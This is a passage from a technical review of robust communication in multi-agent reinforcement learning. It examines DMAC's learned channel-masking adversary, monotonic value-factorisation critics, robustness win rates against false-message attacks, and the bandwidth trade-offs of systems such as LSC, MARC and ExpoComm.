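$K$ is the number of channels, $x$ and $z$ are all the features and masks together, and $f_\omega$ is a network whose weights $\omega$ can't be negative. This restriction ensures monotonicity, meaning that raising any one of the separate values never lowers the total.

Now take any combination of masks and suppose that channel 7 is masked although its own value would be higher if the adversary left it alone. Changing that one choice raises $Q_7$ and leaves the other 35 values as they were, so $Q_{\text{tot}}$ can't fall. Repeating this for every channel leads to the combination in which each masking agent simply makes its own best choice, and no other combination can have a higher total:

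$$\arg\max_{z}Q_{\text{tot}}(x,z)=\Big(\arg\max_{z_1}Q_1(x_1,z_1),\;\dots,\;\arg\max_{z_K}Q_K(x_K,z_K)\Big)$$

The adversary therefore compares two values for each of 36 channels instead of searching 69 billion combinations. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this condition, called Individual-Global-Max, as requiring the best joint action to match the agents' individual best actions taken together.

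The idea comes from QMIX. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that monotonicity is sufficient for the condition, and that the search then takes time proportional to the number of agents. In QMIX, additional networks compute the weights from the state of the world, so the same agent can count for a lot in one situation and little in another. An absolute-value step keeps the weights from going negative, but the biases, which are constants that the network adds, may take either sign. A simpler predecessor, value decomposition networks (VDN), just adds up the separate values.

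The masking agents and the critic learn together by reducing a temporal-difference loss, which is the squared gap between the critic's estimate and a slightly better-informed one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-Q_{\text{tot}}(x,z)\big)^2\Big],\qquad y=r^{\text{adv}}+\gamma\max_{z'}\hat Q_{\text{tot}}(x',z')$$

The target $y$ is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best masks $z'$ at the next step, where the features are $x'$. The hat on $\hat Q_{\text{tot}}$ marks an older copy of the networks, which such methods generally use so that the target doesn't shift with every update. If the critic estimates a value of 0.60 and the target is 0.65, an update raises the estimate slightly and also adjusts the values of the individual masking agents.

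This loss requires a reward for each step, but $J$ in the adversary's reward is a total for the whole episode. If the adversary received $1/(\alpha J+\beta M)$ at every step, it would collect more total reward in a long episode than in a short one with the same result for the team. If $J$ were replaced with the team's reward at that step, the adversary's reward would be undefined whenever the team earned nothing and the adversary made no cuts, because the denominator would be zero.

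Adding up the reciprocals of each step's reward also fails to track how well the team does overall. A team that earns 5 in each of two steps gives the adversary $1/5+1/5=0.4$. A team that earns 1 and then 11 gives it $1/1+1/11\approx 1.09$, although this team has done better. The adversary would therefore learn to make the team's rewards uneven. Rewarding the adversary once, at the end of the episode, would match the formula, but it would then have to work out from a single number which of perhaps thousands of earlier choices had hurt the team. Subtraction avoids all these problems because the differences at each step add up to the difference over the whole episode.

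### Retraining the communication policy

Once the adversary has learned which channels to cut, it masks them while the team's communication policy trains again. Messages sent over these critical channels no longer arrive, so the policy earns a higher reward if it finds another route than if it keeps using them. Random message loss can't apply this pressure efficiently, because it rarely removes only the critical channels.

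Ma and colleagues give an algorithm for training the adversary but no schedule for retraining the team. A schedule would specify how long the team trains, how many of its episodes are free of masks, and whether the adversary keeps learning. These choices matter because training against a single attacker can lead to overfitting, as it did in some of the MA3C and R-MACRL experiments. A DMAC team trained against a frozen adversary might likewise move its traffic from one critical channel to another that the adversary has never learned to cut.

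Retraining changes how T2MAC and I2C choose partners only indirectly, since neither system has a direct way of learning that a channel has become worth using because another one is down. T2MAC scores each link separately, so masking the link from agent 1 to agent 3 doesn't by itself raise the value of the link from agent 2 to agent 3. If the second link is just below the threshold, T2MAC keeps labelling it "cut" until agent 2 learns to send stronger evidence. In I2C, a lost message affects the labels only by changing the critic's values.

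If the action policy also stays fixed during this second stage, the agents can change whom they hear from but not how they respond. An agent that has learned to rely on the colossus and has had little practice with a zealot's messages would then receive those messages without getting better at using them. Training the action policy as well would remove this limit, but it would also make it harder to tell whether any gain came from spreading the messages or from more training.

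### Two channels that can replace each other

The restriction that makes the search cheap also limits what the adversary can learn. Suppose channels A and B bring the same warning to the same agent. If either is cut, the agent still gets the warning over the other, and the team's reward stays at 20. If both are cut, it falls to 12. With both weights set to 1, the adversary's rewards are:

| | Leave B | Cut B |
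|---|---|---|
| **Leave A** | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| **Cut A** | 0.048 | 0.071 |

Cutting both channels is the best attack available, but cutting only one wastes a mask. Whether to cut A therefore depends on what happens to B, and a monotonic critic can't represent this. It must value "leave A" above "cut A" to match the left-hand column, and do the opposite to match the right-hand column. Each masking agent has only one pair of values for a given set of features, so one of the columns has to be wrong.

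The mask penalty is part of the cause. Without it, all the entries except the bottom right one would be 0.050, and a monotonic critic could represent the table exactly. The penalty is meant to make the adversary selective, but it also turns the first of two necessary cuts into a loss.

An inaccurate critic may still lead to the right actions. In one example from Rashid and colleagues, which has the same structure as this table, two agents earn 2 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, and 1 if they differ. QMIX can't represent these payoffs, but its best approximation still gives the value 8 to the right pair of actions. The best approximation can also favor the wrong pair, as in a game discussed in *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020), where two agents have three actions each. The best pair of actions earns 8, any other pair that includes one of these two actions earns −12,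 and the remaining pairs earn 0. The best monotonic approximation gives the best pair a value of −12 and gives its highest value to a pair that earns 0.

Both results assume that the critic gives equal weight to every combination of actions. In practice, a combination has more influence the more often the agents try it, as Rashid and colleagues point out in *Weighted QMIX*. An adversary that has learned to leave A and B alone will rarely cut both at once, so it has little evidence that doing so would help.

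One can calculate how much experimenting the adversary needs in the two-channel example. Suppose each masking agent cuts its channel in a small share $q$ of the training samples, independently of the other. Both cuts then occur together in a share $q^2$. If the critic simply adds up the separate values, as VDN does, each masking agent learns the average effect of its own cut:

$$(1-q)\Big(\frac{1}{21}-\frac{1}{20}\Big)+q\Big(\frac{1}{14}-\frac{1}{21}\Big)$$

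The first bracket is the small loss from cutting A while B still works, and the second is the large gain from cutting A when B is already down. The total is positive only if $q$ is greater than $1/11$ (about 9%). Below that, both masking agents learn to leave their channels alone. The best possible monotonic critic ranks the double cut highest once $q$ exceeds about 2%. At 1%, the double cut appears in only one sample out of 10,000, and the monotonic approximation with the smallest error ranks leaving both channels alone highest.

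These thresholds assume that the critic finds the best approximation and that nothing else affects the reward. A real adversary has 34 other masking agents experimenting at the same time, so the effect of one rare double cut may be hard to detect. More redundancy also raises the thresholds. If three channels carry the same warning and the team's reward falls to 12 only when all three are down, $q$ must reach about 31% with the additive critic before any of the masking agents learns to cut.

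This suggests that DMAC's adversary may get weaker as the team improves. The retraining is supposed to give the team a second route for whatever it used to send over its critical channel. Once the team has one, neither route is worth cutting alone, and an adversary that keeps training may learn to do nothing. This is an inference from the reward and the critic, and no one has measured it in DMAC. If it is right, the pressure to spread messages would fade once most of the important information had two routes, and the team might never develop a third. The adversary's failure to do harm would then be good evidence that the team can survive losing one channel, but poor evidence that it can survive losing two.

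If EMAI's masking agents controlled channels, their best choice with the same pair would be to mask one and leave the other, because they earn a bonus for every mask that does no harm. The channel they left would show up as important. DMAC's adversary would identify neither channel, because it looks for a single damaging cut.

### Critics that might find the pair

The obvious remedy is a more flexible critic, and Ma and colleagues mention that QPLEX could replace theirs. QPLEX can represent any set of values that satisfies the Individual-Global-Max condition, including the table for channels A and B, but training isn't guaranteed to find the right values.

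*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang et al., 2026) examines where such methods settle. It calls a joint action a stable point if a system that prefers it will still prefer it after refitting its values. With a monotonic critic and $q$ at 1%, the two-channel example has two stable points, which are leaving both channels alone and cutting both. An adversary that starts with either choice gathers data that confirm it, so the attack it learns depends on where it starts.

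According to Tao and colleagues, QPLEX has the same weakness. It stays at the best joint action if it starts there, but it can also have several inferior stable points where it will stay. With the weighted version of QMIX, the best joint action isn't a stable point in some games. Replacing DMAC's critic with either method could help in some cases, but neither guarantees that the adversary will find a pair of substitutes.

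Their own method learns in rounds. The payoff of the joint action found in one round becomes the baseline for the next, which counts only improvements on that baseline and sets everything else to zero. This happens to suit the two-channel example well. Suppose the first round settles on leaving both channels alone, for 0.050. In the second round, the payoffs for leaving both, cutting A and cutting B all become 0, and the payoff for cutting both becomes 0.021. The first of the two cuts no longer looks like a loss, so a monotonic critic can represent the new table exactly. The adversary must still try the double cut occasionally to discover its higher payoff, and it has to train for several rounds. Tao and colleagues tested the method with ordinary teams, not masking agents, on predator-prey tasks and StarCraft, where it beat the existing methods.

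Another option is to drop the restriction on the weights. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that the restriction isn't needed if the agents mostly take the actions they currently consider best. Their analysis covers critics that fit every payoff perfectly. They argue that among these, any solution where the agents' separate choices don't form the best joint action is unstable, so learning moves away from it. In their experiments, QMIX without the restriction reliably found the best joint action in small matrix games and did better than the restricted version on harder benchmarks.

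In the main text, Hu and colleagues' stability argument assumes that whenever the current joint action isn't the best one, some agent can improve the result by changing its own choice. This is false when two channels can replace each other, a case DMAC has to handle. An adversary that leaves both channels alone gets 0.050, and changing either choice alone lowers this to 0.048. The result improves only when both choices change together. An unrestricted critic could still discover this improvement through experiments, as the results on matrix games suggest, but the stability argument doesn't show that it will. The restriction was also meant to ensure that the 36 separate choices together form the critic's own best combination, and without it they might not.

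The masking agents could also choose one after another, each knowing the earlier choices. The agent for channel B could then learn to cut B when A has already been cut, and the agent for A could learn that cutting A is useful because B is cut afterward. This would remove the conflict between the two columns of the table, but each step would require 36 successive decisions instead of 36 simultaneous ones.

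For a team of nine, one could check the learned adversary by testing every pair of channels. The 36 channels form only 630 pairs, so cutting each pair for 100 episodes and recording the team's win rate would take 63,000 episodes and no further training. If the worst pair does much more damage than the adversary does with two cuts, the adversary has missed a stronger attack. The true worst case could be worse still, because a channel may matter only at certain moments and this test cuts the same two channels throughout each episode. Running the test before and after retraining would show whether the team had gained any protection against losing two channels at once, or only against the cuts its adversary had learned to make.

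## What DMAC's robustness tests show

Ma and colleagues don't test DMAC by cutting channels. After retraining a team, they send it false messages and count how often it still wins. These are the win rates for T2MAC on the StarCraft map 1c3s5z, where the effect is easy to see:

| | Original team | After DMAC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 81.2% | 83.7% | +2.5 points |
| Under a learned attack | 27.8% | 60.4% | +32.6 points |
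| Lost to the attack | 53.4 points | 23.3 points | −30.1 points |

Retraining removed a little over half the damage, but the attack remained a serious problem. The retrained team won 60% of its battles under attack, compared with 84% when there was no attack.

The full experiment covers T2MAC and I2C on StarCraft, Cooperative Navigation, Traffic Junction and Predator Prey, with AME and R-MACRL as the competing defences.

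### The two attacks

Both attacks come from the AME paper by Sun and colleagues. One replaces messages with random ones from the range that real messages can take. The other uses reinforcement learning to find messages that minimize the victim's reward.

Sun and colleagues describe an agent that moves based on the average position its teammates report. An attacker can learn to send extreme coordinates. If seven of eight teammates truthfully report position 0 and the attacker makes the eighth report 80, the average shifts to 10. A random position would usually shift it less, but they regard random messages as a strong attack too, because a random message can be very far from the original.

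DMAC's tests measure the whole team's win rate, whereas the AME experiments measure a single victim's reward. A StarCraft team can often win with one confused unit out of nine, so the fall from 81.2% to 27.8% suggests that the attack either reached several agents or misled one at decisive moments.

The strength of such an attack depends on how many messages it may change. Sun and colleagues varied this number, but Ma and colleagues report only one win rate for each attack, so readers can't tell whether the retrained team's win rate falls gradually as the attack changes more messages or collapses at some point.

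The choice of attacks has one advantage: DMAC's teams trained with missing messages and then faced false ones, so they can't have memorised the attack. A team tested against the adversary it trained with can look robust merely because it has learned how that adversary behaves. Preparation for one disturbance doesn't always carry over to another, as MA3C's comparison with random noise showed, so an improvement of 32.6 points is a good result.

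For the 60.4% to be a fair measure of robustness, the attacker must also have been trained against the retrained team. False messages that fool the original T2MAC team may not fool the retrained one, which chooses different partners. R-MACRL's first filter, for example, did worse once its attacker could adapt to it.

### Checking the headline figures

Ma and colleagues state that DMAC improves T2MAC's win rate under the learned attack by 47.9% to 81.9%. These are relative improvements over AME and R-MACRL, not percentage points:

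$$\text{improvement}=\frac{w_{\text{DMAC}}-w_{\text{baseline}}}{w_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $w$ is a win rate under attack. An increase from 40% to 60% is a 50% improvement by this formula, but a gain of only 20 percentage points. In StarCraft, DMAC's win rate under attack was 60.4%, so a gain of 81.9 points would have been impossible.

Relative figures also make the same gain look larger when the baseline is weak. Raising the win rate from 25% to 45% is an improvement of 80%, and raising it from 50% to 70% is an improvement of 40%, though the team wins 20 more episodes per hundred in both cases.

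The lower end of the stated range for Traffic Junction is wrong. In the paper's table, DMAC's advantage over AME is 38.6%, so the range should be 38.6% to 81.9%. The other three headline ranges match the table. The error doesn't change the ranking, but the summary most readers will see omits the smallest gain.

The corrected range also allows an estimate of how well the filters did in StarCraft. If DMAC's 60.4% was between 38.6% and 81.9% better than each filter, the filters' win rates were between

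$$\frac{60.4}{1.819}\approx 33.2\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{60.4}{1.386}\approx 43.6\%$$

DMAC therefore beat the filters by between 17 and 27 points. The filters beat the undefended team by 5 to 16 points, recovering between 10% and 30% of the points lost to the attack, compared with 61% for DMAC.

### A higher win rate with no attack

DMAC's teams also won more often when nothing disturbed them, by 2.1 to 5.7 points. This is unusual for a defence. With AME, by contrast, considering fewer messages at a time makes an agent safer under attack but lowers its score when there is no attack.

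The higher win rates fit Ma and colleagues' explanation that the original team was stuck in a local optimum. Masking the channels it relied on most could have led it to better ones, which it kept using after the masks were removed.

Extra training would explain the improvement equally well. The retrained team has had more practice than the original, which won 81.2% of its battles. An increase of 2.5 points means winning about one in eight of the battles it previously failed to win, which ordinary further training could plausibly achieve.

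Masks may also improve learning without improving the team's communication pattern. Message-Dropout, which does not identify critical channels, improved results even when every message was available during testing. If DMAC's gain came about the same way, an equal number of random masks would have produced the same gain.

Whatever caused the rise without an attack can't account for much of the result under attack. If extra practice made the team better at fighting in general and added the same 2.5 points in both conditions, about 30 of the 32.6 points would remain unexplained. Extra practice could still have helped in other ways, for example by teaching the agents to rely more on their own observations, so the comparison team would also have to be tested under attack.

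### When random messages did more harm

In Traffic Junction, random messages did slightly more damage to the undefended T2MAC team than the learned attack, which was supposed to be the strongest. Random messages reduced the team's win rate to 43.6%, while the learned attack reduced it to 45.8%.

If both attacks can change the same messages, the best possible learned attack would do at least as much damage as the random one, because at least one choice of messages must do at least the average damage of random messages. The learned attacker evidently did not find its best strategy, perhaps because it had to search a very large set of possible messages, or because collisions are too rare for it to learn which message caused one.

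The 2.2-point difference may be due to chance. Distinguishing two win rates this close with the usual 95% confidence would take about 3,900 test episodes for each, even with no variation between training runs. But a tie would lead to the same conclusion, because a learned attack that does only as much damage as random messages is far from the worst case.

In DMAC's results, a win rate under a learned attack measures how well the team copes with that particular attacker, and a better attacker would lower it. In Traffic Junction, there is direct evidence that a better attacker exists, at least for the undefended team. Reporting the lower of the two win rates for each team would be a simple improvement. Training several attackers from different random starting points and keeping the most damaging one would be better.

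The StarCraft result for the original team is less concerning, because the attack clearly works, cutting the team's win rate from 81.2% to 27.8%. But the attack could have missed the retrained team's weaknesses. Weaknesses are harder to find when important information travels by several routes, so the high win rate after retraining may partly reflect a less successful attack.

### Were AME and R-MACRL suitable opponents?

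Both filters are established defences against false messages, which makes them reasonable choices. But they face conditions here that neither was designed for.

AME tolerates fewer false messages when agents hear from fewer teammates. If the team on 1c3s5z communicates at the 56% rate reported for T2MAC, each agent receives four or five messages per step instead of eight. With four messages, AME can tolerate only one false message, and its guarantee for continuous actions then holds only if it considers one message at a time. Under that limit, an agent can't combine the colossus's report with a stalker's, even when a decision requires both.

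R-MACRL cannot restore a message that has been replaced at random, because nothing of the original remains. Its performance against the learned attack depends on whether it trained against similar attackers. DMAC therefore outperformed a filter that may have been facing an unfamiliar kind of message.

The comparison is still useful despite both difficulties. A defence for selective communication has to work when agents communicate selectively, and the tests show that these two defences don't do very well there. But we can't tell much from the results about how DMAC would compare with a defence built for the same conditions. MA3C and ADMAC, which both appeared before DMAC, would be tougher baselines.

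The tests also lack a team without communication. The AME experiments included a silent agent, which showed when a victim would be better off ignoring its messages. This comparison is especially important in StarCraft, where QMIX reached 97% on the same map without messages. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the game version, training time and learning method may all differ. Still, 60.4% is far below 97%, and one would want to know what a silent version of T2MAC achieves before concluding that its messages are worth protecting on this map.

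### From false messages to lost channels

DMAC's central claim is about losing critical channels, so the tests with false messages provide only indirect evidence about it. The strength of that evidence depends on how receivers use their messages.

In principle, agents that can withstand the worst false messages can also withstand lost ones. An attacker that can write anything into a message can write zeros, so the most damaging false message on a channel does at least as much harm as silence. Sun and colleagues similarly describe communication failures as no worse than adversarial attacks. But this reasoning holds only if the attack is the worst possible one, and the Traffic Junction result shows that a learned attack can be weaker. The false messages must also reach the same channels that might fail.

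T2MAC's formulas show why a spread of messages might help with both problems. Under Dempster's rule, a message of zeros leaves the receiver's beliefs unchanged if it stands for zero evidence. A false message can pull the receiver towards the wrong action.

Suppose an agent has no evidence of its own and should brake. Each true message has a belief of 0.75 in braking and an uncertainty of 0.25, and a false message has the same belief in accelerating. The numbers are invented, but the formula is T2MAC's:

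| Teammates sending a message | One message masked | One message false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no belief in either action | 0.75 for accelerating |
| 2 | 0.75 for braking | 0.43 for each action |
| 4 | 0.98 for braking | 0.94 for braking |

An agent that relies on one sender has no other source if that sender's message is lost or falsified. A false message is worse, because the agent then confidently does the wrong thing. If the agent has four senders, losing or falsifying one message hardly matters. If DMAC's retraining led agents to consult more teammates with the same information, T2MAC's win rate under attack should rise even though the team never saw a false message in training.

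More senders help when the attacker can change only a fixed number of messages, but not when it can change a fixed share of them. If it can falsify half of the messages an agent receives, two of the four are false and the agent is again undecided.

In I2C, a missing message may do as much harm as a false one. Agents send their observations as messages, and a receiver that has never seen a missing message may misread the row of zeros that replaces it. In Cooperative Navigation, for instance, zeros for position and velocity could look like a teammate standing still at the centre of the map. Retraining with masks should fix this if the agents' action policies also learn during retraining, because the agents would see many rows of zeros. They would then do much better in a test with cut channels, but the improvement would come from learning to read zeros rather than from using more channels.

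DMAC's gains may also come from agents learning to pay less attention to messages in general, because their messages often disappear in training. False or missing messages would then do less harm, even if the team used its channels no more evenly. The T2MAC team in StarCraft can't have learned to ignore messages entirely, since it lost 23.3 points under attack and would otherwise have lost nothing. But it may well have learned to rely on them less.

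Cutting every channel at once would help to separate the two explanations. A team that had learned to depend less on messages should keep more of its win rate than the original team. A team that had instead found extra routes for important information would have no such advantage, because all its routes would be gone. A second test would cut only the most critical channel, where extra routes should help a great deal.

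Message-Dropout and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* both include tests with lost messages, and *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* evaluates its messages over lossy channels and under tight limits on message size. DMAC already has an adversary that masks critical channels, so Ma and colleagues could easily have measured the win rate under the adversary's masks before and after retraining, but their main text doesn't report this test.

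### Missing error bars and comparison teams

DMAC's main text gives win rates without error bars, which matters more for some results than others. Reinforcement learning often produces very different teams from different random seeds, as it did in MA3C's Hallway experiments.

Suppose that win rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each average comes from five separate runs, the number Sun and colleagues used. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of

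$$10\times\sqrt{\tfrac15+\tfrac15}\approx 6.3\text{ points}$$

The gain of 32.6 points under attack is about five standard errors, so it would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The undisturbed gain of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the gain under attack would be 2.6 standard errors, which is still fairly convincing but not overwhelming.

These calculations are too pessimistic because they treat the original and retrained teams as unrelated. DMAC starts from an existing team, so one can compare each team with its own earlier version and check how much the change varies between teams. If five teams each gained 2 to 3 points, the average gain would be believable even though it is small. Publishing the results for each run would settle the question without new training.

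The largest gap in the design is the lack of a comparison with random masking. DMAC's learned adversary is worthwhile only if it matters which channels are masked. Random message loss is very easy to add, and plain dropout worked well against lost messages in Simple Tag. Random loss seldom removes a whole group of critical channels, which gives a learned adversary an advantage, but the size of that advantage in DMAC's four tasks is unknown.

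Several comparison teams, all starting from the same trained T2MAC or I2C team, would help to identify the source of the gains:

| Team retrained for the same time with | If DMAC does better than this team |
|---|---|
| No masks | The gain doesn't come from extra training alone |
| The same number of masks on random channels | It matters which channels the adversary cuts |
| The same number of masks on the busiest channels | Learning which channels are critical works better than counting messages |

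The comparison with the busiest channels is the strictest because a simple rule can pick them without learning. If that rule did as well as DMAC, most of the method's components would be unnecessary, although the idea of retraining a team without the channels it relies on most would still hold.

Ma and colleagues put their ablations in an online appendix, which is in an anonymous repository that is hard to locate and may contain some of these comparisons. Ablations remove one part of a method at a time, so they can show whether the graph embedding, the critic or the learned choice of channels contributes anything. Without them, the published win rates support DMAC as a whole but can't show which of its parts are responsible.

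The paper has been public as a preprint since April 2025. No peer-reviewed version or independent replication appears to be available, so the win rates come from one group's experiments. The paper isn't listed in the agent-based and multi-agent systems section of the proceedings of IJCAI 2025, a large AI conference, but it could have been published under another subject heading or elsewhere. A replication could cover most of what is missing without repeating all four tasks. It would retrain T2MAC on 1c3s5z with learned and random masks over several seeds, then test it with channels actually cut.

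## What a more even spread of communication costs

Ma and colleagues judge the overhead of DMAC only by how often, on average, the team uses each channel. Spreading communication can also raise or lower the load on the busiest channel and change the size of messages, and retraining takes computation. These other forms of overhead don't always rise with the total number of messages.

Suppose a car needs one warning at each of ten steps, and two teammates can both supply it, one over channel A and the other over channel B:

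| | Messages on A | Messages on B | Total | Warnings lost if A fails for all ten steps | Warnings lost if an adversary cuts the best single channel at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B in turn | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Both at every step | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Taking turns makes the traffic perfectly even without adding a message, and it halves both the load on A and the damage if A breaks down. But it doesn't protect against an adversary that cuts whichever channel is in use. That protection requires sending two copies of every warning, which doubles the traffic and leaves A as busy as before.

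### DMAC's traffic before and after retraining

Ma and colleagues report channel frequencies for StarCraft and Predator Prey. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a measure of unevenness that one can compare across teams with different amounts of traffic:

| | Mean | Busiest channel | Quietest channel | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC, StarCraft | 28.6 → 28.4 | 47.3 → 42.5 | 8.2 → 15.2 | 14.0 → 9.0 | 0.49 → 0.32 |
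| I2C, StarCraft | 30.0 → 28.2 | 51.2 → 41.2 | 8.0 → 15.0 | 13.6 → 8.8 | 0.45 → 0.31 |
| T2MAC, Predator Prey | 23.9 → 26.1 | 44.2 → 36.5 | 8.5 → 15.5 | 12.6 → 7.2 | 0.53 → 0.28 |
| I2C, Predator Prey | 24.0 → 26.2 | 44.3 → 36.4 | 8.1 → 15.1 | 12.4 → 7.3 | 0.52 → 0.28 |

Unevenness fell by about a third in StarCraft and by nearly half in Predator Prey. The number of channels is fixed, so the mean is proportional to total traffic. In StarCraft, total traffic stayed the same for T2MAC and fell by 6% for I2C. In Predator Prey, it rose by about 9% for both. The busiest channel carried 10% to 20% less traffic in all four cases.

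The traffic is still uneven after retraining. The busiest 30% of T2MAC's channels in StarCraft must carry about 36% to 45% of the messages, compared with 40% to 50% before.

Frequencies averaged over time can't show how the StarCraft agents spread their communication more evenly without an apparent downside. The channels could be taking turns, as described in the table of warnings, so that each message still has no copy. Or the agents might have dropped some useless messages and used the room for copies of important ones.

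If the frequencies are totals per episode, they also depend on how long the episodes last. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems*, counted every transmission from one agent to another in a hunting task with five agents. IC3Net sent 343 messages per episode and needed 25.6 steps, while another system, MAGIC, sent 331 and needed 13.5. MAGIC sent nearly twice as many messages at each step, but its total was slightly lower because it finished sooner. A retrained DMAC team that won faster could likewise send more messages at each step without raising its average per episode.

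The same experiment shows that a team can send fewer messages if it takes more time. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' own design passes messages in one direction through an ordered series of agents. It used 70% fewer messages than MAGIC but took about 20% more steps to finish the hunt.

DMAC's averages don't measure message size, latency or energy. Sending a message to a distant teammate instead of a nearby one doesn't change the message count, but a radio may need more power to reach the distant one.

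### Sending more messages by making them smaller

A team can use more channels within a fixed bandwidth if it shortens its messages. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, express this as a single budget for each agent:

$$\sigma\times k\times d\le\beta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the fraction of the team that an agent sends to, $k$ is the number of rounds of messages per step, and $d$ is how many numbers each message contains. With one round and $\beta=8$, an agent can send 16 numbers to half the team or 8 numbers to everyone.

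Whether a team can perform well with shorter messages depends partly on its design. In CommNet, an agent's message is the same internal vector that it uses to choose its action, so a shorter message also leaves the agent less capacity for making that choice. SLIM, a system by Canesse and colleagues, compresses the message separately and keeps the internal vector at full size. They trained it with seven message budgets from 1 to 64. Performance remained good as the budget shrank, apart from a small drop in Traffic Junction at the lowest levels.

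Canesse and colleagues also compared two versions of CommFormer, a system that can learn a fixed set of links. The version with half the links could send longer messages within the same budget, but it scored lower and varied more between runs. This result favours many short messages over a few long ones, at least for CommFormer. They didn't test the sparse version on Traffic Junction because a fixed set of links doesn't suit cars whose relevant partners keep changing.

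The paper acknowledges that its budget omits several features of a real network, including packet headers, latency, lost packets and competition for the radio channel. Headers alone can change the comparison. Suppose every message needs a 20-byte header and each number takes 4 bytes. In a team of nine, an agent that sends 16 numbers to each of four teammates uses $4\times(20+64)=336$ bytes. Sending 8 numbers to each of its eight teammates uses $8\times(20+32)=416$ bytes, which is 24% more for the same total of 64 numbers.

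Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, report a 71.4% reduction in bandwidth from compressing messages and sending them only when needed. That would let three and a half times as much communication fit into the original bandwidth. Agents in ETCNet, a system described in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors*, also send messages only when necessary. But if an adversary can cut channels, a receiver can't distinguish a lost warning from a teammate with nothing to report unless the agents also exchange regular signals that the link is working.

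*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* directly tests shorter messages with a method called MARC. Each agent broadcasts ten numbers per step. During training, another network predicts the agents' next observations from their earlier observations and messages. Its errors are added to the training loss, which encourages messages that contain information about the next observations.

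To shorten a message, the sender applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the ten numbers as ten weights on cosine waves. It sends only some of these weights, and the receiver uses them to reconstruct an approximation of the original message. At 40% compression, the sender transmits six weights. The experiments cover messages of eight, six, four and two numbers. Performance fell as the messages got shorter, but in one StarCraft task the team still did much better with compressed messages than with no communication. The paper plots these results without giving exact win rates.

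In the channels the paper describes as "lossy", compression removes detail from messages, but every message still arrives. The results therefore don't show how well MARC performs when a channel is cut. Compression could make partial losses worse, because each of the six weights contributes to all ten reconstructed numbers, so losing one weight changes the whole message.

MARC's evidence that its messages are more precise is also weaker than it looks, because the figures could reflect a change of scale alone. On a StarCraft map with two agents, the messages ranged from about −10 to 10 without the prediction network and from about −4 to 4 with it. Their differential entropy, a measure of how spread out the values are, fell from 2.065 to about 1.28. Dividing every value by 2.5 would lower the entropy by $\ln 2.5\approx 0.92$, more than the observed drop of 0.78, without changing what the messages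 convey.

### The adversary's size

DMAC takes more compute to train as the number of channels grows, because every channel needs its own masking agent. A team of 9 needs 36 masking agents, a team of 10 needs 45, and a team of 100 needs 4,950. In a 60-step episode, the masking agents make 2,160 decisions for the team of 9 and 297,000 for the team of 100.

The masking agents may be able to share a network, since Ma and colleagues describe one policy network that takes the features of any two agents as input. This would save memory, but the adversary would still have to run the network once per channel, and its critic would have to combine 4,950 values. The adversary would also have to learn from one shared reward which of its choices had hurt the team. The largest team in the DMAC experiments has ten agents, and the main text gives no training times, so the amount of computation needed for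 large teams is unknown.

However, training happens only once, while the team sends messages at every step. The adversary isn't needed once retraining ends. For ten robots that will work together for years, a few extra days of training may matter less than a 9% rise in radio traffic. For a hundred robots, setting the communication structure by design may be more practical.

### LSC: concentrating traffic on purpose

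Sheng and colleagues call their system of elected group leaders LSC. A network gives each agent a weight of 0, 1 or 2 based on what the agent observes. An agent becomes a leader if no other agent within a set radius has a higher weight or already leads. A leader steps down if one with a higher weight comes within range. For example, an agent that has just spotted the target can get a high weight and take over its group.

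Members then report to their leader, the leaders exchange summaries, and each leader passes the result back to its members. The election involves a discrete choice that gradients can't pass through, so the network that assigns the weights is trained separately, by reinforcement learning with the task's reward. Learning the weights this way worked much better than giving every agent the same weight.

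The saving is large in big teams. The following counts are for 64 agents, with LSC in eight groups of eight, and leave out any messages needed for the election:

| | Messages per step | Sent and received by the busiest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent messages every other | 4,032 | 126 |
| One central agent relays everything | 126 | 126 |
| LSC | 168 | 28 |

LSC needs slightly more messages than a single central agent, but its busiest agent handles less than a quarter as many as the central agent would. It uses only 84 of the 2,016 channels, and each carries two messages per step. No channel is overloaded, but every message passes through one of eight leaders. If a leader drops out, its seven members lose contact with the rest of the team until they have a new leader.

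Sheng and colleagues tested LSC in a battle of 64 agents against 64 stronger and faster enemies. With LSC, the team lost an average of 39.4 agents per battle, compared with 43.6 when agents communicated only with their neighbours, 48.5 with a central relay and 55.8 without communication. In a second task, 12 agents had to occupy four landmarks with exactly three agents at each. LSC got three agents to a landmark 156 times in the tests, compared with 80 for the central relay.

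Concentrated communication can therefore perform very well when nothing goes wrong. Sheng and colleagues didn't test what happens when a leader fails, so they didn't measure how much robustness is lost in exchange for this efficiency. Frequent elections should limit the damage from a failed leader, but an adversary could attack the next one.

### ExpoComm: few partners and short paths

*Exponential Topology-Enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ExpoComm, a system without leaders. It places the agents in a random circular order, and each agent sends messages to the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places ahead.

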